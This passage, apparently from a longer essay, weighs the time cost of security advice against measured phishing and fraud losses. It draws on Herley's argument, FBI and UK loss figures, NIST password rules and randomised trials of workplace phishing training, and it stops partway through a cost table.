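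Whether it is rational to ignore security advice also depends on who bears the loss. Under American rules, a customer who reports an unauthorised electronic transfer within two days of discovering it is liable for at most $50, even if careless. Some banks promised to refund everything. The customer then risks mainly time, while the bank risks the money. Customers can therefore reasonably ignore advice that the bank has good reason to give.

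### Certificate warnings

A certificate is a file that helps a browser check that it has reached the real owner of a web address. It is meant to stop an attacker on the network from secretly sitting between the user and, say, a bank. The browser shows a warning if the certificate has expired, names a different site or lacks the signature of a recognised authority.

According to Herley, practically all the certificate warnings that users saw came from legitimate sites with badly maintained certificates. Phishing sites rarely had certificates, and the few that did had valid ones, so neither kind set off a warning. He could find no evidence that a certificate warning had ever saved a user from harm. That puts the expected benefit of heeding the warnings close to zero, so almost any effort they demand outweighs it. The effort was not trivial, because Firefox made users click through several pages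 before they could visit a site with a faulty certificate.

Heeding the warnings did not fully protect users either. Herley lists six ways to reach PayPal, such as typing the name into a search engine or clicking a bookmark, and four of them began with an unencrypted connection. An attacker who controlled the network could use that connection to redirect the user to a fake site with its own valid certificate, and the browser would show no warning.

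This case shows a limit of the test. Herley recognises that attackers avoid faulty certificates because browsers warn about them, so the warnings may be part of the reason p is so low. The test can show that users gain little from extra care while the existing protections are in place, but not what would happen without them. Herley does not suggest abolishing certificates.

### The worst case and the average

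Herley thinks experts overrate their advice because they have the worst case in mind. In the worst case, an attacker guesses someone's weak, reused password, gets into their email and from there takes over everything else, but usually nothing happens.

The bank that warned every customer about losing €400 was using a victim's loss, when the average loss across all customers was €2. If a fraction p of people become victims, a victim's loss is 1/p times the average loss. For phishing, p is 0.0037, so a victim loses about 270 times the average, and the ratio grows as attacks become rarer.

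Herley also suggests that users collectively understand the risks better than experts. His evidence for this is thin. He infers from people's behaviour that they have judged the advice not worth the effort, but people who had never thought about the matter would ignore the advice too.

Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018), in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, tested how well people weigh such costs. They gave 150 online workers a simulated bank account that could hold up to $5 of real money. Every evening a program might "hack" the account and empty it. The researchers offered participants two-factor authentication, which required a code sent by text message at each login. They told participants the risk of a hack (1%, 20% or 50%) and how much of that risk two-factor authentication would remove (50% or 90%). To work out whether each person had made the better choice, they timed the logins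 and valued the time at the person's estimated wage.

Slightly more than half of the choices were rational in this sense. At medium risk, 58% of participants chose well in the first round and 69% in the second. People took risks and costs into account, but their earlier behaviour predicted their choices better, because they tended to stick with their first choice.

Participants did worst when the risk was lowest. With $5 in the account, a 1% risk and 50% protection, the codes saved an expected 2.5 cents each evening, which is worth about 12 seconds at the minimum wage. Presumably, most of the mistakes in this group came from people who turned the codes on when they weren't worth the trouble. Herley's estimate of the phishing risk is even lower, and real users don't see the odds. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that users have worked out the risks for themselves.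 But advice can be not worth following even if people ignore it out of laziness, so the experiment doesn't refute Herley's cost-benefit test.

### What better advice would look like

Herley ends with five recommendations for people who give security advice:

1. Find out how much harm users really suffer, starting with the victimisation rate. Most of the harm is lost time, not lost money.
2. Keep the cost of advice in proportion to that rate, and aim it at the people most at risk where possible.
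3. Withdraw advice that no longer addresses a current threat.
4. Put the rest in order of importance.
5. Treat users' time as valuable.

Targeting advice at the people most likely to benefit is the most promising option in practice. Suppose a piece of advice takes five minutes a year to follow and halves the risk of a ten-hour loss. If 0.37% of users fall victim each year, it saves the average user 1.1 minutes, which is less than the time it takes. In a group where 5% fall victim, it saves 15 minutes, so it is well worth following. Using data from their experiment, Redmiles and colleagues similarly calculated that urging everyone to use two-factor authentication could cause a net loss, while urging only people with higher risks or lower costs could produce a gain. Herley gives the example of a project that put lessons in place of phishing pages that had been taken down, so only people who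 had clicked on a phishing link spent time on the lessons.

Lists of security advice grow because whoever withdraws an old tip takes the blame if something goes wrong and gains nothing if all goes well. The American government's computer emergency team offered users 51 security tips, each with at least a page of explanation, and readers had no way to tell which mattered most.

Herley says that much security advice, perhaps most, has some benefit, and in a note at the end of the paper he asks readers not to take it as encouragement to ignore security policies. His evidence is narrower than his conclusion that most advice is a poor tradeoff, since phishing is the only one of his three cases with a usable estimate of the victimisation rate. An alternative abstract on his Microsoft page makes the more careful claim that the burden of following advice exceeds the direct losses in the cases where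 he could estimate the benefit.

In Herley's examples, the least worthwhile advice requires effort every day. By contrast, a settings change that takes two minutes and lasts five years averages 24 seconds a year. By his figures for phishing, the change would save as much time as it takes if it reduced the risk by 18%.

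## Does the argument hold for today's losses and today's advice?

Herley estimated in 2009 that phishing cost the average American internet user about 33 cents a year, plus about two minutes of clean-up time. Americans now report far larger losses to online crime, but most of that money goes to scams that persuade people to send it themselves. His conclusion about reading web addresses therefore still holds with current figures, though it doesn't extend to advice about sending money.

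### American losses in 2025

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers complaints to the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where Americans report online crime. It records just over a million complaints and $20.9 billion in losses. Phishing and spoofing drew more complaints than any other crime but ranked only 13th by losses, at $215.8 million. The FBI defines them as unsolicited messages or calls that pose as a company and ask for personal, financial or login details.

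We can redo Herley's calculation by assuming 260 million online adults and valuing an hour at $35. Both are round figures, close to today's adult population and average pay.

1. Reported phishing losses come to $215.8 million / 260 million = $0.83 per person.
2. At $35 an hour, $0.83 is worth 1.4 minutes.
3. The FBI separately mentions $359.7 million lost when criminals took over financial accounts, often by posing as the bank's support staff. Some of this may already be in the phishing total. Adding all of it brings the loss to $2.21 per person, or 3.8 minutes.
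4. The FBI doesn't count clean-up time, so Herley's estimate of 2.2 minutes has to stand. The total is then 6.0 minutes a year.

Reading addresses for a minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, about 60 times the average person's loss. Even ten seconds a day would take ten times the loss. Valuing time at Herley's $14.50 an hour instead of $35 makes the stolen money equivalent to more minutes, but the total loss is still only 11.4 minutes.

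This may leave out some of the damage, because the FBI gives each complaint only one crime type. If a criminal phishes an email password and uses the mailbox to send a company a fake invoice, the FBI may count the loss as business email compromise, fraud that diverts business payments, rather than phishing.

| Reported American losses, 2025 | Total | Per online adult | Worth, at $35 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
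| Phishing and spoofing | $0.22 billion | $0.83 | 1.4 minutes |
| Account takeover | $0.36 billion | $1.38 | 2.4 minutes |
| Personal data breach | $1.31 billion | $5.06 | 8.7 minutes |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $11.72 | 20 minutes |
| Investment fraud | $8.65 billion | $33.26 | 57 minutes |
| All online crime | $20.88 billion | $80.30 | 138 minutes |

Even if phishing caused every loss in the first four rows, which surely overstates its share, the average loss including clean-up time would be 35 minutes a year, well short of the 61 minutes that ten seconds a day adds up to. A minute a day from every online adult would be worth $55 billion a year, more than two and a half times the reported losses from all online crime.

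### Losses that nobody reports

An unknown number of victims never report the crime, as CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* points out. Since nobody has a reliable reporting rate, it is more useful to ask how much would have to be missing to change the result. If the true monetary loss is k times the reported one, the average person loses

2.2 + 3.8k minutes a year.

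The 2.2 minutes doesn't grow with k because Herley's victimisation rate came from measurements of phishing sites and browsers, not from complaints. Advice that takes a minute a day would need a k of about 96 to break even, meaning that victims report only 1% of what they lose. Advice that takes ten seconds a day would need a k of about 15. Both figures assume that the advice prevents all phishing. If it prevented half, the ten-second advice would need a k of about 31.

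Even allowing for under-reporting, losses are therefore very unlikely to be large enough to justify advice that takes users a minute a day. The case against advice that takes only a quick glance is less certain, especially if some phishing losses are also recorded under other crime types.

British figures are a partial check because they come from banks, which know about victims who never contact the police. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body, separates fraud by how the money left the account. The last two columns below assume 55 million adults and £18 an hour.

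| Reported British losses, 2025 | Total | Per adult | Worth, at £18 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal gets into a bank account and moves money | £104 million | £1.90 | 6.3 minutes |
| Criminal shops remotely with stolen card details | £424 million | £7.70 | 26 minutes |
| Victim makes the payment after being deceived | £576 million | £10.48 | 35 minutes |

The £1.90 lost to account break-ins is of the same order as the American $2.21, which is mildly reassuring, although the categories don't match exactly. Phishing also contributes to card fraud, because criminals trick people into revealing the one-time codes that confirm a purchase. But UK Finance describes data stolen from retailers and other third parties as a major driver of online card fraud, and reading addresses can't prevent that. Even if reading addresses prevented every loss in the first two rows, it would save only 32 minutes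 a year.

Card fraud also supports Herley's view that victims mostly lose time. The average loss per case of remote card fraud fell from £300 to £132 in about a decade, and banks refund almost all of the money. If each of the 3.2 million cases in 2025 took an hour to sort out, that would come to 3.5 minutes per British adult.

### When the bank pays, and when it doesn't

Herley argued that users had even less reason to follow advice because banks absorbed most of the losses. This is still broadly true when a thief logs in with a phished password, because Regulation E, the American rule Herley cited, limits the customer's liability for unauthorised transfers.

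But the rule generally gives no such protection to customers who make the transfer themselves, even if a criminal talked them into it. Many of today's largest losses come from such transfers. Fake cryptocurrency investments alone cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, about twelve times the combined losses from phishing and account takeover.

British law has gone further. Since October 2024, banks have had to refund customers whom scammers trick into making a payment, unless the customer was grossly negligent. Banks can cap the refund at £85,000 and deduct up to £100, according to The Independent's *£173m returned to APP fraud victims in first year of new reimbursement*. The PSR (2026), Britain's payments regulator, reports that victims got back 88% of the money covered by the rules in the first 18 months.

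The rules cover only payments between UK accounts, and victims must claim within 13 months. Reimbursement is capped at £85,000, so someone who sends £150,000 to a fake fund could lose £65,000 even if the rules apply in full. UK Finance, which counts a wider range of payments, including those sent abroad, found that victims recovered 61% of their losses in 2025, and 48% for investment scams.

The PSR has so far seen no sign that people become careless once they know that the bank will pay. Banks rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care, and the share has fallen recently. This is a weak measure of caution, since it also depends on how strictly banks judge their customers. Better evidence comes from a review by the consultancy Frontier Economics, which estimated that the policy had reduced losses by £73 million a year and the number of scams by nearly 35,000.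 The PSR credits the incentives, noting that the firms with the most fraud beforehand improved the most. The rules split the cost of refunds equally between the sending and receiving banks, as another PSR (2026) report explains, so both have a reason to stop the payment. Anderson's account of incentives would predict this result.

Where victims do bear the loss, advice can be worth following. The average online adult in America loses the equivalent of 57 minutes a year to investment fraud. Suppose a rule to talk to someone independent before putting money into a new investment took the average person ten minutes a year. Following it would be worth the time if it prevented 18% of the losses. Unlike reading addresses, following the rule takes no time on days when a person isn't investing.

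It may not prevent 18%, however. UK Finance says warnings during a payment may catch scams in which the money goes to someone other than the intended recipient, but people who believe in an investment will probably go ahead anyway.

### Small averages and ruinous losses

An average of a few minutes a year doesn't reflect the harm to someone who loses their savings. The average IC3 complaint involved a loss of $20,699. Among complainants who gave their age, those in their twenties lost an average of about $5,000 and those aged 60 or over about $38,000.

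Losing everything is also worse than the expected loss suggests, because the last $10,000 matters more to most people than the first. Economists often represent this with logarithmic utility, which assumes that halving someone's wealth hurts equally whether they are rich or poor. Take a woman with $100,000 who has a 0.1% chance each year of losing $90,000. Her expected loss is $90. With logarithmic utility, the most she should pay to remove the risk is the x that satisfies

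ln(100,000 − x) = 0.999 ln(100,000) + 0.001 ln(10,000),

which is about $230.

Protection is therefore worth 2.6 times as much to her as her expected loss. But the time spent reading addresses for a minute a day is worth about 60 times the average phishing loss, so a factor of 2.6 is too small to justify the habit. The objection is stronger against using one average for everybody. A retired person with large savings may have good reason to follow advice that would waste a student's time, which is a reason to aim advice at people with the most to lose. A delay on unusually large transfers would be better still, since it would protect them even when they forget the advice.

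### Harm to other people

A stolen account can also hurt people other than its owner. At the German universities, attackers used one institution's mailboxes to phish another. A user who weighs only their own time and money will ignore this harm and take too little care.

Herley's calculation partly allows for this. He compares the effort of all users with the losses of all victims and banks, so money stolen from a third party counts if it is recorded as a phishing loss. The 35-minute estimate above goes further by including every reported case of business email compromise.

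Even that estimate omits some harm to others. The FBI put 2025 losses from ransomware, malicious software that blocks access to a computer system until the victim pays, at $32 million. It warns that this figure is artificially low because it excludes lost business, wages, equipment and outside help, and because some victims report no amount. If a phished password lets ransomware into a hospital, most of the cost is left out of the calculation.

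The objection is therefore strongest at work, where one login can expose an entire organisation. An employer can reasonably ask for more care than an employee would choose, but it has to count the wages it pays for the time that care takes. Harm to others is also a reason to involve parties other than the user, such as the mail provider, which can cap how much an account sends.

### Do people really weigh the costs?

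Herley claims that users who reject advice are behaving rationally, but he comes close to making this true by definition. He writes that "if observed user behavior forms the scales", users have decided that the burden of advice is too great for the benefit. If rejecting advice proves that the advice isn't worthwhile, and following it would have proved that it is, no behaviour could count against his claim.

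To test the argument, someone has to work out the better choice independently and then see whether people make it. An earlier experiment by Christin and colleagues found that 43% of participants would run an unknown program on their computer for a dollar. We can't tell whether that was reckless without knowing if the expected harm was more than a dollar.

Redmiles and colleagues solved this problem with their simulated bank, because they set the risk themselves. Of their 150 recruits, 125 finished the first five-day round and 107 of these finished a second. Some started with $5 and could keep it by logging in every day. Others started with $1 and earned another dollar a day, up to $5. With H as the stated chance of a hack and P as the share of that risk that login codes would remove, the researchers calculated

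value of the codes = P × H × $5,

cost of the codes = time spent on them × $4.97 an hour,

where $4.97 was their estimate of what such workers earned. With a 20% risk and 50% protection, the codes were worth 50 cents, or about six minutes of a worker's time. The formula counts the risk once although the program ran every evening, so it probably undervalues the codes somewhat.

| Risk | Better choice | Chose it in round 1 | Chose it in round 2 |
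|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | No codes | 33% | 46% |
| Medium | Depends on time spent | 48% | 58% |
| Highest | Codes | 63% | 75% |
| All participants | | 48% | 58% |

(The paper's introduction gives higher figures for medium risk, 58% and 69%, which don't match its detailed results.)

In the first round, participants chose no better than if they had tossed a coin. In the lowest-risk group, where codes were never worthwhile, 67% of people turned them on, compared with 63% in the highest-risk group, where codes were always worthwhile. People seem to have learned something from a round of experience, after which the figures were 54% and 75%. A statistical model of the first round, covering all the experimental conditions, did show that people were more likely to choose codes when the stated risk was higher, but those conditions, including risk, explained only about 15% of the variation.

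Habit mattered more, as people's first-round choices explained about 35% of the variation in the second round. Adding the time they had spent logging in raised this to 52%. People who started with $5 were also keener on codes than those who had to earn it, which suggests that people cared more about keeping money than gaining it.

People in the low-risk group accepted protection that wasn't worth their time, the opposite of what Herley describes. But people may treat their savings differently from a $5 stake, and the participants were younger and better educated than Americans in general.

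To argue for targeting, Redmiles and colleagues imagined a website where a quarter of workers had a 20% annual risk of losing a week's earnings to a hacker, and the rest had a 1% risk. Requiring codes from everyone would cost $275 of time a week per 1,000 workers and save $148. If only those who stood to gain used codes, they would cost $32 and save $128. The risks are invented, so these totals are only an illustration.

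Herley's critique of untestable claims also applies to security experts. In a 2016 paper, *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, he argued that observation can show that a system is insecure but never that it is secure. Suppose an expert says that users are unsafe unless they change their passwords every month. If a user ignores this advice and gets hacked, the claim seems confirmed, but if the user comes to no harm, that may just be luck. It is therefore much easier for experts to discover that they left out a necessary precaution than that they included an unnecessary one, so the list of precautions keeps growing.

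The remedy is to state the claim so that evidence could count against it. For example, a comparison between two groups of users could refute the claim that monthly changes halve the number of stolen accounts. The claim that users are rational also needs to be testable. Its strong form did badly in the experiment, although Herley's cost-benefit test doesn't depend on it.

### Old password rules

Some of the advice that Herley criticised has since lost its official backing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets login standards for federal agencies, and many other organisations follow them voluntarily. In July 2025 it published a new edition of *Digital Identity Guidelines*, by Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues (2025). According to Netwrix's *NIST password guidelines*, a summary by a security company, the new edition prohibits two familiar demands:

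- **Regular changes.** Organisations must not make users change their passwords on a schedule. The 2024 draft, as TechSpot reported, still required a change when there was evidence that someone had compromised the password.
- **Composition rules.** Organisations must not insist on a mixture of capitals, digits and symbols. People meet such rules in predictable ways, for example by replacing a letter with a similar-looking digit, so the passwords become harder to remember without becoming much harder to guess.

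NIST asks for longer passwords instead. In the draft, it required at least eight characters, recommended at least 15, and told websites to accept passwords of at least 64 characters so people could use whole phrases.

If inventing and learning a new password takes five minutes, dropping scheduled monthly changes saves an hour a year for each account. By the figures above, that is ten times what the average American loses to phishing and account takeover.

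People may still believe old advice is current after it has been officially withdrawn. In *Clarify recommendations about password expiration*, a public comment on the draft, Hickford (2024) asked NIST to state plainly that passwords shall not expire. He wrote that many security professionals he had worked with still believed NIST recommended expiry, as it had in the 2000s. This is one person's experience, but it fits Herley's observation that nobody gains much by withdrawing old advice.

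The rule against reusing passwords has held up better, mainly because it now takes less effort to follow. Herley objected that users would have to remember almost four times as many passwords. A password manager, a program that creates, stores and fills in passwords, reduces this to one. Suppose it takes an hour to set up and lasts five years, or 12 minutes a year on average. If it also cuts five seconds of typing from each of three logins a day, it saves 91 minutes a year. ΔCost is then negative, so by the test ΔCost < Δp·H the manager is worth having even if it barely reduces the risk.

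Those numbers are illustrative, and some people will spend more time on a password manager than it saves them, particularly if it works badly on their phone or they lock themselves out. Anyone who gets into the manager also gets every password in it. But unique passwords do help, because criminals routinely try passwords stolen from one website on others.

### Warnings that people heed

Browser warnings require attention only when something seems wrong, so they should do better on Herley's test than daily vigilance if people heed them. But in 2009 Herley cited a survey of more than 400 users in which a majority ignored certificate warnings under a wide variety of conditions.

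Later measurements of real browsing were more encouraging. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt recorded how people responded to more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through about a quarter of Chrome's warnings about phishing and malware, and about a tenth of Firefox's. They clicked through certificate warnings much more often, 70% of the time in Chrome and 33% in Firefox.

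The gap between phishing and certificate warnings is roughly what we would expect if people learn which warnings are usually false. It doesn't prove that people reason carefully, because the warnings also looked different, and Firefox took more clicks to dismiss a certificate warning than Chrome did. Clicking through a warning isn't always a mistake either, since someone who recognises a badly maintained site may be right to continue. But most people who saw a phishing warning turned back without having to read a web address.

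## How much protection does phishing training buy, and at what cost?

Browser warnings help only after someone has identified the fake site. For phishing emails that arrive earlier, many employers rely on embedded training, which gives lessons to staff who click in a simulated phishing message. An employer can test the lessons by showing them to some staff and not to others. In the largest such trials, researchers found a small benefit, no clear effect, or some harm.

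### The San Diego trial

The healthcare organisation that Ho and colleagues studied is UC San Diego Health, a university medical centre. In 2023 it randomly divided its staff into five groups of about 3,950 people and sent everyone one simulated phishing email in each of eight months. People in the control group who clicked saw an ordinary error page. In the other four groups, people who clicked saw one of these lessons:

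- a page of general tips on phishing
- a page of tips about the email they had just clicked on
- a quiz about an example phishing email
- a quiz about the email they had just clicked on

There were ten emails, and different people received them in different orders. The choice of email affected the failure rate far more than any lesson did. 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about resetting an Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy.

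| Subject of the fake email | Control group | Average of the four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Enrolment for benefits | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |
| Average of all ten emails | 13.8% | 12.0% |

The raw gap between trained and untrained staff was 1.7 percentage points. Ho and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that adjusted for the email, the month and each person's earlier failures. They estimated that the odds of failing (the chance of clicking divided by the chance of not clicking) were 9.5% lower in the trained groups, with a margin of error from 5.0% to 13.7%. That reduction would lower a failure rate of 13.8% to about 12.7%, a smaller effect than the raw gap suggests.

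Both figures are averages over everyone in the trained groups, including people who had not yet clicked on any of the emails and so had never seen a lesson. In a typical month, only about 10% of recipients clicked. Avoiding one email was also weak evidence that someone didn't need the lesson, since hundreds of people who avoided the first seven emails clicked on the eighth.

The trial is limited to one employer, and it counts clicks, though some people who click would stop before typing a password. The error page may also have taught the control group something, because an attentive employee could guess what had happened.

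### Few people read the lesson

Staff completed only 24% of the lessons. More than half of the visits to a lesson ended within ten seconds, and between 37% and 51%, depending on the type of lesson, lasted no measurable time, though a few of these may come from browsers that blocked the timer. Only 5.5% lasted more than 90 seconds. People completed 23% of their first lessons and 24% of later ones, so boredom with repeated lessons doesn't explain the low completion rate.

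Employees who finished a quiz had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than those who received one but didn't finish it. This is the most encouraging result in the trial, but it is subject to selection bias. Although the hospital randomly chose who received a quiz, employees decided whether to finish it, and someone who finishes an optional security quiz may well be more careful with email anyway.

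Ho and colleagues reply that if the result were due to careful people being more likely to finish, people who finished a page of tips should also have done better, and they didn't. This is some evidence that the quizzes taught people something. But finishing a quiz meant answering every question, whereas finishing a page of tips only meant clicking a button at the bottom, so the people who finished quizzes may have been more conscientious. Comparing everyone who was due to get quizzes with everyone who was due to get tips avoids this problem. Averaged over the ten emails, their failure rates were 12.0% and 12.1%. If the quizzes do work on those who finish them, too few people finished for the effect to show in these averages.

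The same problem affects a more worrying result, that each additional page of tips a person completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of failing the next test. Only people who keep failing can complete several lessons, so those who did were unusually susceptible to begin with. The researchers suspect the tips themselves because they adjusted for the number of earlier failures and saw no such increase with quizzes, but their adjustment may not have captured everything that makes a person prone to clicking.

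UC San Diego Health also makes all its staff take an annual security course. With no untrained group, Ho and colleagues could only compare people who had taken the course recently with people who had taken it long ago. In earlier research, knowledge from such courses faded within one to five months, so if the course protected people, those who had just taken it should have clicked on phishing links less often. They clicked about as often as people who were overdue for the next course. This comparison would not detect a benefit that never faded, but such a benefit would be surprising for a course that employers repeat every year.

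### Other trials with an untrained group

Training did worse in an earlier trial at a large Swiss company than it did in San Diego. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) followed 14,733 employees for 15 months and sent each of them eight simulated phishing emails. Half the employees saw a page of advice if they fell for one. This half clicked 3,593 times (6.1% of the emails they were sent), and the untrained half clicked 3,087 times (5.2%).

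A questionnaire suggested one explanation. Among respondents who remembered the training page, 43% said it had made them feel safe and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the company had just blocked a real attack. Only 151 of the 1,000 people who received the questionnaire completed it, so the evidence for this explanation is weak.

The company also tested warnings by adding a line above some of the emails to say that they looked suspicious. The warnings worked much better than the lessons. People clicked on about 10.1% of emails without a warning, 3.6% of those with a short warning and 3.3% of those with a detailed one. The test somewhat overstates the benefit of warnings, because the company put them only on the simulated emails. In everyday use they would also appear on harmless messages, and people would learn to ignore some of them.

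Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, then tried to find out which part of embedded training makes it effective. They sent three simulated phishing emails to 4,554 employees of a Swiss company and counted a failure only if someone submitted login details. Among people who failed at least once, 7.9% of the control group failed all three times, compared with 0.7% of those who got immediate lessons. But a simple email telling people that they had failed, and that another failure would mean compulsory training, did about as well. In this group, 1.5% failed all three times, and people clicked on fewer links than those who got lessons.

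Lain and colleagues conclude that embedded training works by reminding people about phishing, not by teaching them anything. The design doesn't quite prove this, because the email contained a mild threat and also went to the employee's manager. Still, the content of the lesson seems to have added little. Requiring people who had failed twice to go through the material brought no significant improvement, and neither did promising a box of chocolates for reporting a phishing email. Sending the lesson the next day worked as well as showing it immediately.

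Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested compulsory training at an American financial technology firm. There, 12,049 employees took a video course, half of them with interactive exercises, and 462 others received no training until the trial was over. Each employee then received one simulated phishing email. The failure rate was 10.5% with training and 9.8% without.

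Their title claims more than the trial can support. With only 462 untrained people, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.8 points either way, so the true effect could be a benefit as large as San Diego's. Training also seemed to help more with difficult emails than with easy ones. Rozema and Davis dismiss this pattern as insignificant, although by their own calculation a pattern this strong would appear by chance in only about one in 70 trials. Roughly 170 untrained people received a difficult email, so the pattern should be tested again with a larger control group.

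In 2014, Caputo and colleagues found no significant effect from phishing training in a randomised trial with three rounds of emails, according to a summary by Ho and colleagues.

| Trial | Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Clicks per email | 13.8% | 12.0% |
| Lain and colleagues, first trial | Clicks per email | 5.2% | 6.1% |
| Rozema and Davis | Clicks per email | 9.8% | 10.5% |
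| Lain and colleagues, second trial | Failed all three tests, among those who failed any | 7.9% | 0.7% |

Given these trials, the usual commercial training product is unlikely to prevent more than a small share of clicks. The trials don't show that all training is useless. Employers, lessons and emails differed across the trials, and nobody has run a large trial of, say, individual coaching by a live instructor.

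### Why other studies look better

Most published research is more favourable. Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024) pooled the results of 69 studies of security training in a meta-analysis. They measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people normally differ. Training had a large effect on knowledge and attitudes, at 1.02. Its effect on behaviour was 0.36, with a margin of error from −0.09 to 0.80, so it could be zero. Prümmer says in Cybersecurity Dive that trainers have become extremely good at changing the precursors of behaviour but not behaviour itself.

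Laboratory studies mostly measure knowledge. *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (2026), for example, tested 51 students with a multiple-choice quiz, which two groups took after 30 minutes of training. Students in such a study know they are being tested and have nothing else to do, and the trained ones have just studied the subject. An employee with a full inbox has none of these advantages, and in San Diego the typical employee spent less than ten seconds on the lesson.

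Studies of real workplaces have a different weakness, as many lack an untrained group for comparison. Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues report one of the best results in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025). They sent more than 13,000 simulated emails to about 1,300 employees of a European holding company during 2024. Anyone who fell for one had to complete a short course before going back to work. Successful attacks halved within six months.

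The company trained everybody, so we don't know what would have happened without training. The emails also varied widely in how many people they fooled. One that imitated a work-tracking system fooled 36% of recipients, while a fake parcel notice fooled nobody. An employer that sent San Diego's vacation email in January and its Outlook email in December would have seen failures fall by 94% without any training.

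Most evidence from companies that sell training has the same problem. *Research Finds Training Can Produce Huge Reductions in Phishing Success* reports figures from KnowBe4 in which 33.1% of employees fail before training and the rate falls by 86% within a year, to under 5%. KnowBe4 also supplied the annual course in San Diego, where Ho and colleagues found no sign that taking it recently made any difference.

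Another vendor, NINJIO, says in its *Study* (2026) that 70% of employees who failed a simulated attack did not repeat the mistake after coaching. But in the second trial by Lain and colleagues, at least 68% of those in the control group who failed once did not fail again, although the company gave them no coaching and didn't tell them they had failed. Many people who click have had a momentary lapse and will do better next time whatever their employer does.

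The choice of statistical method can also decide the result. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. Everyone who clicked saw a lesson. The researchers estimated how a click, together with its lesson, changed the chance of clicking on the next email:

- A simple comparison between people who had clicked and people who hadn't gave an increase of 11.6 points. Most of this reflects lasting differences between people, since some are always more likely to click.
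- Comparing each person only with himself or herself gave a decrease of 8.8 points. This looks like a triumph for training, but the method is known to go wrong when there are only a few observations per person.
- Methods that correct for these problems gave an increase of between 1.4 and 7.1 points.

Even the corrected estimate doesn't show that the lessons did harm, because it compares people who clicked and saw a lesson with people who did neither, and everyone at the university who clicked saw a lesson. Hydari and colleagues also found almost no increase when the lesson explained how the email had played on people's feelings and urged them to report such emails. That finding would be useful if it held up, but with 17 campaigns it is hard to separate the lesson's effect from the email's. The lessons about feelings, for instance, only followed emails that appealed to curiosity.

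Some of the favourable studies are harder to dismiss. Ho and colleagues describe one by Siadati and colleagues, who analysed eight months of simulated phishing at a company with 19,000 employees. The company chose the emails at random, which deals with the problem that some are easier to spot than others, and training seemed to help people recognise persuasive ones. But it didn't randomly choose whom to train. Researchers who studied about 5,000 Israeli employees also concluded that simulated emails work, according to a summary from Tel Aviv University, though Ho and colleagues say the study lacked a true control group. And in a survey of 7,089 Korean organisations, those that spent more time on training had fewer security incidents. The survey is valuable because it counts real incidents instead of clicks on fake emails, but organisations that train more may also spend more on other security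 measures.

### When one click is enough

Suppose an attacker emails 20 people at a company where 10% of recipients click. If clicks are independent, the chance of at least one click is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. If training lowers that rate by the 1.7 points found in the San Diego study, to 8.3%, the chance falls to 1 − 0.917^20, or 82%. The attacker can make up the difference by emailing 25 people instead of 20.

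Training therefore does little where one click is enough for an attack to succeed. Where each click causes separate damage, training prevents 17% of the damage by reducing the expected number of clicks from 2.0 to 1.66.

With technical controls in place, training removes a larger share of the risk but lowers it by fewer percentage points. If only one click in 14 leads to an infection, as in the NCSC's invoice case, training lowers the chance of at least one infection among the 20 recipients from 13.4% to 11.2%. That is a reduction of about two percentage points, or a sixth of the risk. Without the controls, training lowered the chance by five or six points, which was only about a sixteenth of the risk.

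### Staff as an alarm

The same mathematics helps the defender when staff report phishing, because one report can be enough to protect everyone who has not yet opened the email. In Lain and colleagues' first trial, employees had a button for reporting suspicious messages and used it on about 9.4% of the simulated emails. Roughly a tenth of the reports arrived within five minutes of the email and 30% to 40% within half an hour.

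At these rates, if an attacker sends the same email to 100 people, there is a 61% chance that at least one of them reports it within five minutes and about a 96% chance within half an hour. People kept reporting throughout the 15 months, and reported more when they were told they had been right.

About 68% of employees' reports were correct. More than 21,000 employees had the reporting button, but an automatic filter sorted their reports first, so the IT department had to look at only about 1.5 emails a day. In the last five months, the reports exposed 252 real phishing campaigns made up of 28,830 emails.

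A report doesn't help people who have already clicked, and clicks can come as quickly as reports. Rozema and Davis compared the first report with the first click for 17 of their simulated emails, and the report came first for nine, typically by about half an hour. To use that half hour, a security team probably needs software that automatically removes the reported email from other inboxes.

Getting more staff to report phishing emails could be a better argument for training than reducing clicks, but there is little evidence that training increases reporting. In Rozema and Davis's trial, 9.7% of trained staff reported the email, against 8.9% of untrained staff, a difference well within the margin of error. Ho and colleagues did not study reporting, so their results would not show such a benefit. An employer can in any case provide a reporting button, and thank people for using it, without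 buying a course.

### What an avoided click costs

None of these trials measured the cost of training per click prevented, but we can roughly estimate it for an employer with 1,000 staff. Every figure in the table is an assumption except the number of lessons, which follows from San Diego's failure rate of about 12% for trained staff. We again value an hour of ordinary staff time at $35.

| Yearly cost for 1,000 staff | Assumption | Amount |
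|---|---|---|
| Handling the simulated emails | 12 per person, 20 seconds each | $2,300 |
| Lessons | 1,440 lessons, 30 seconds each | $400 |
| Licences | $15 per person | $15,000 |
| Running the campaigns | 10 hours a month of a specialist's time at $60 | $7,200 |
| Stress and loss of trust | Left out | $0 |
| Total | | About $25,000 |

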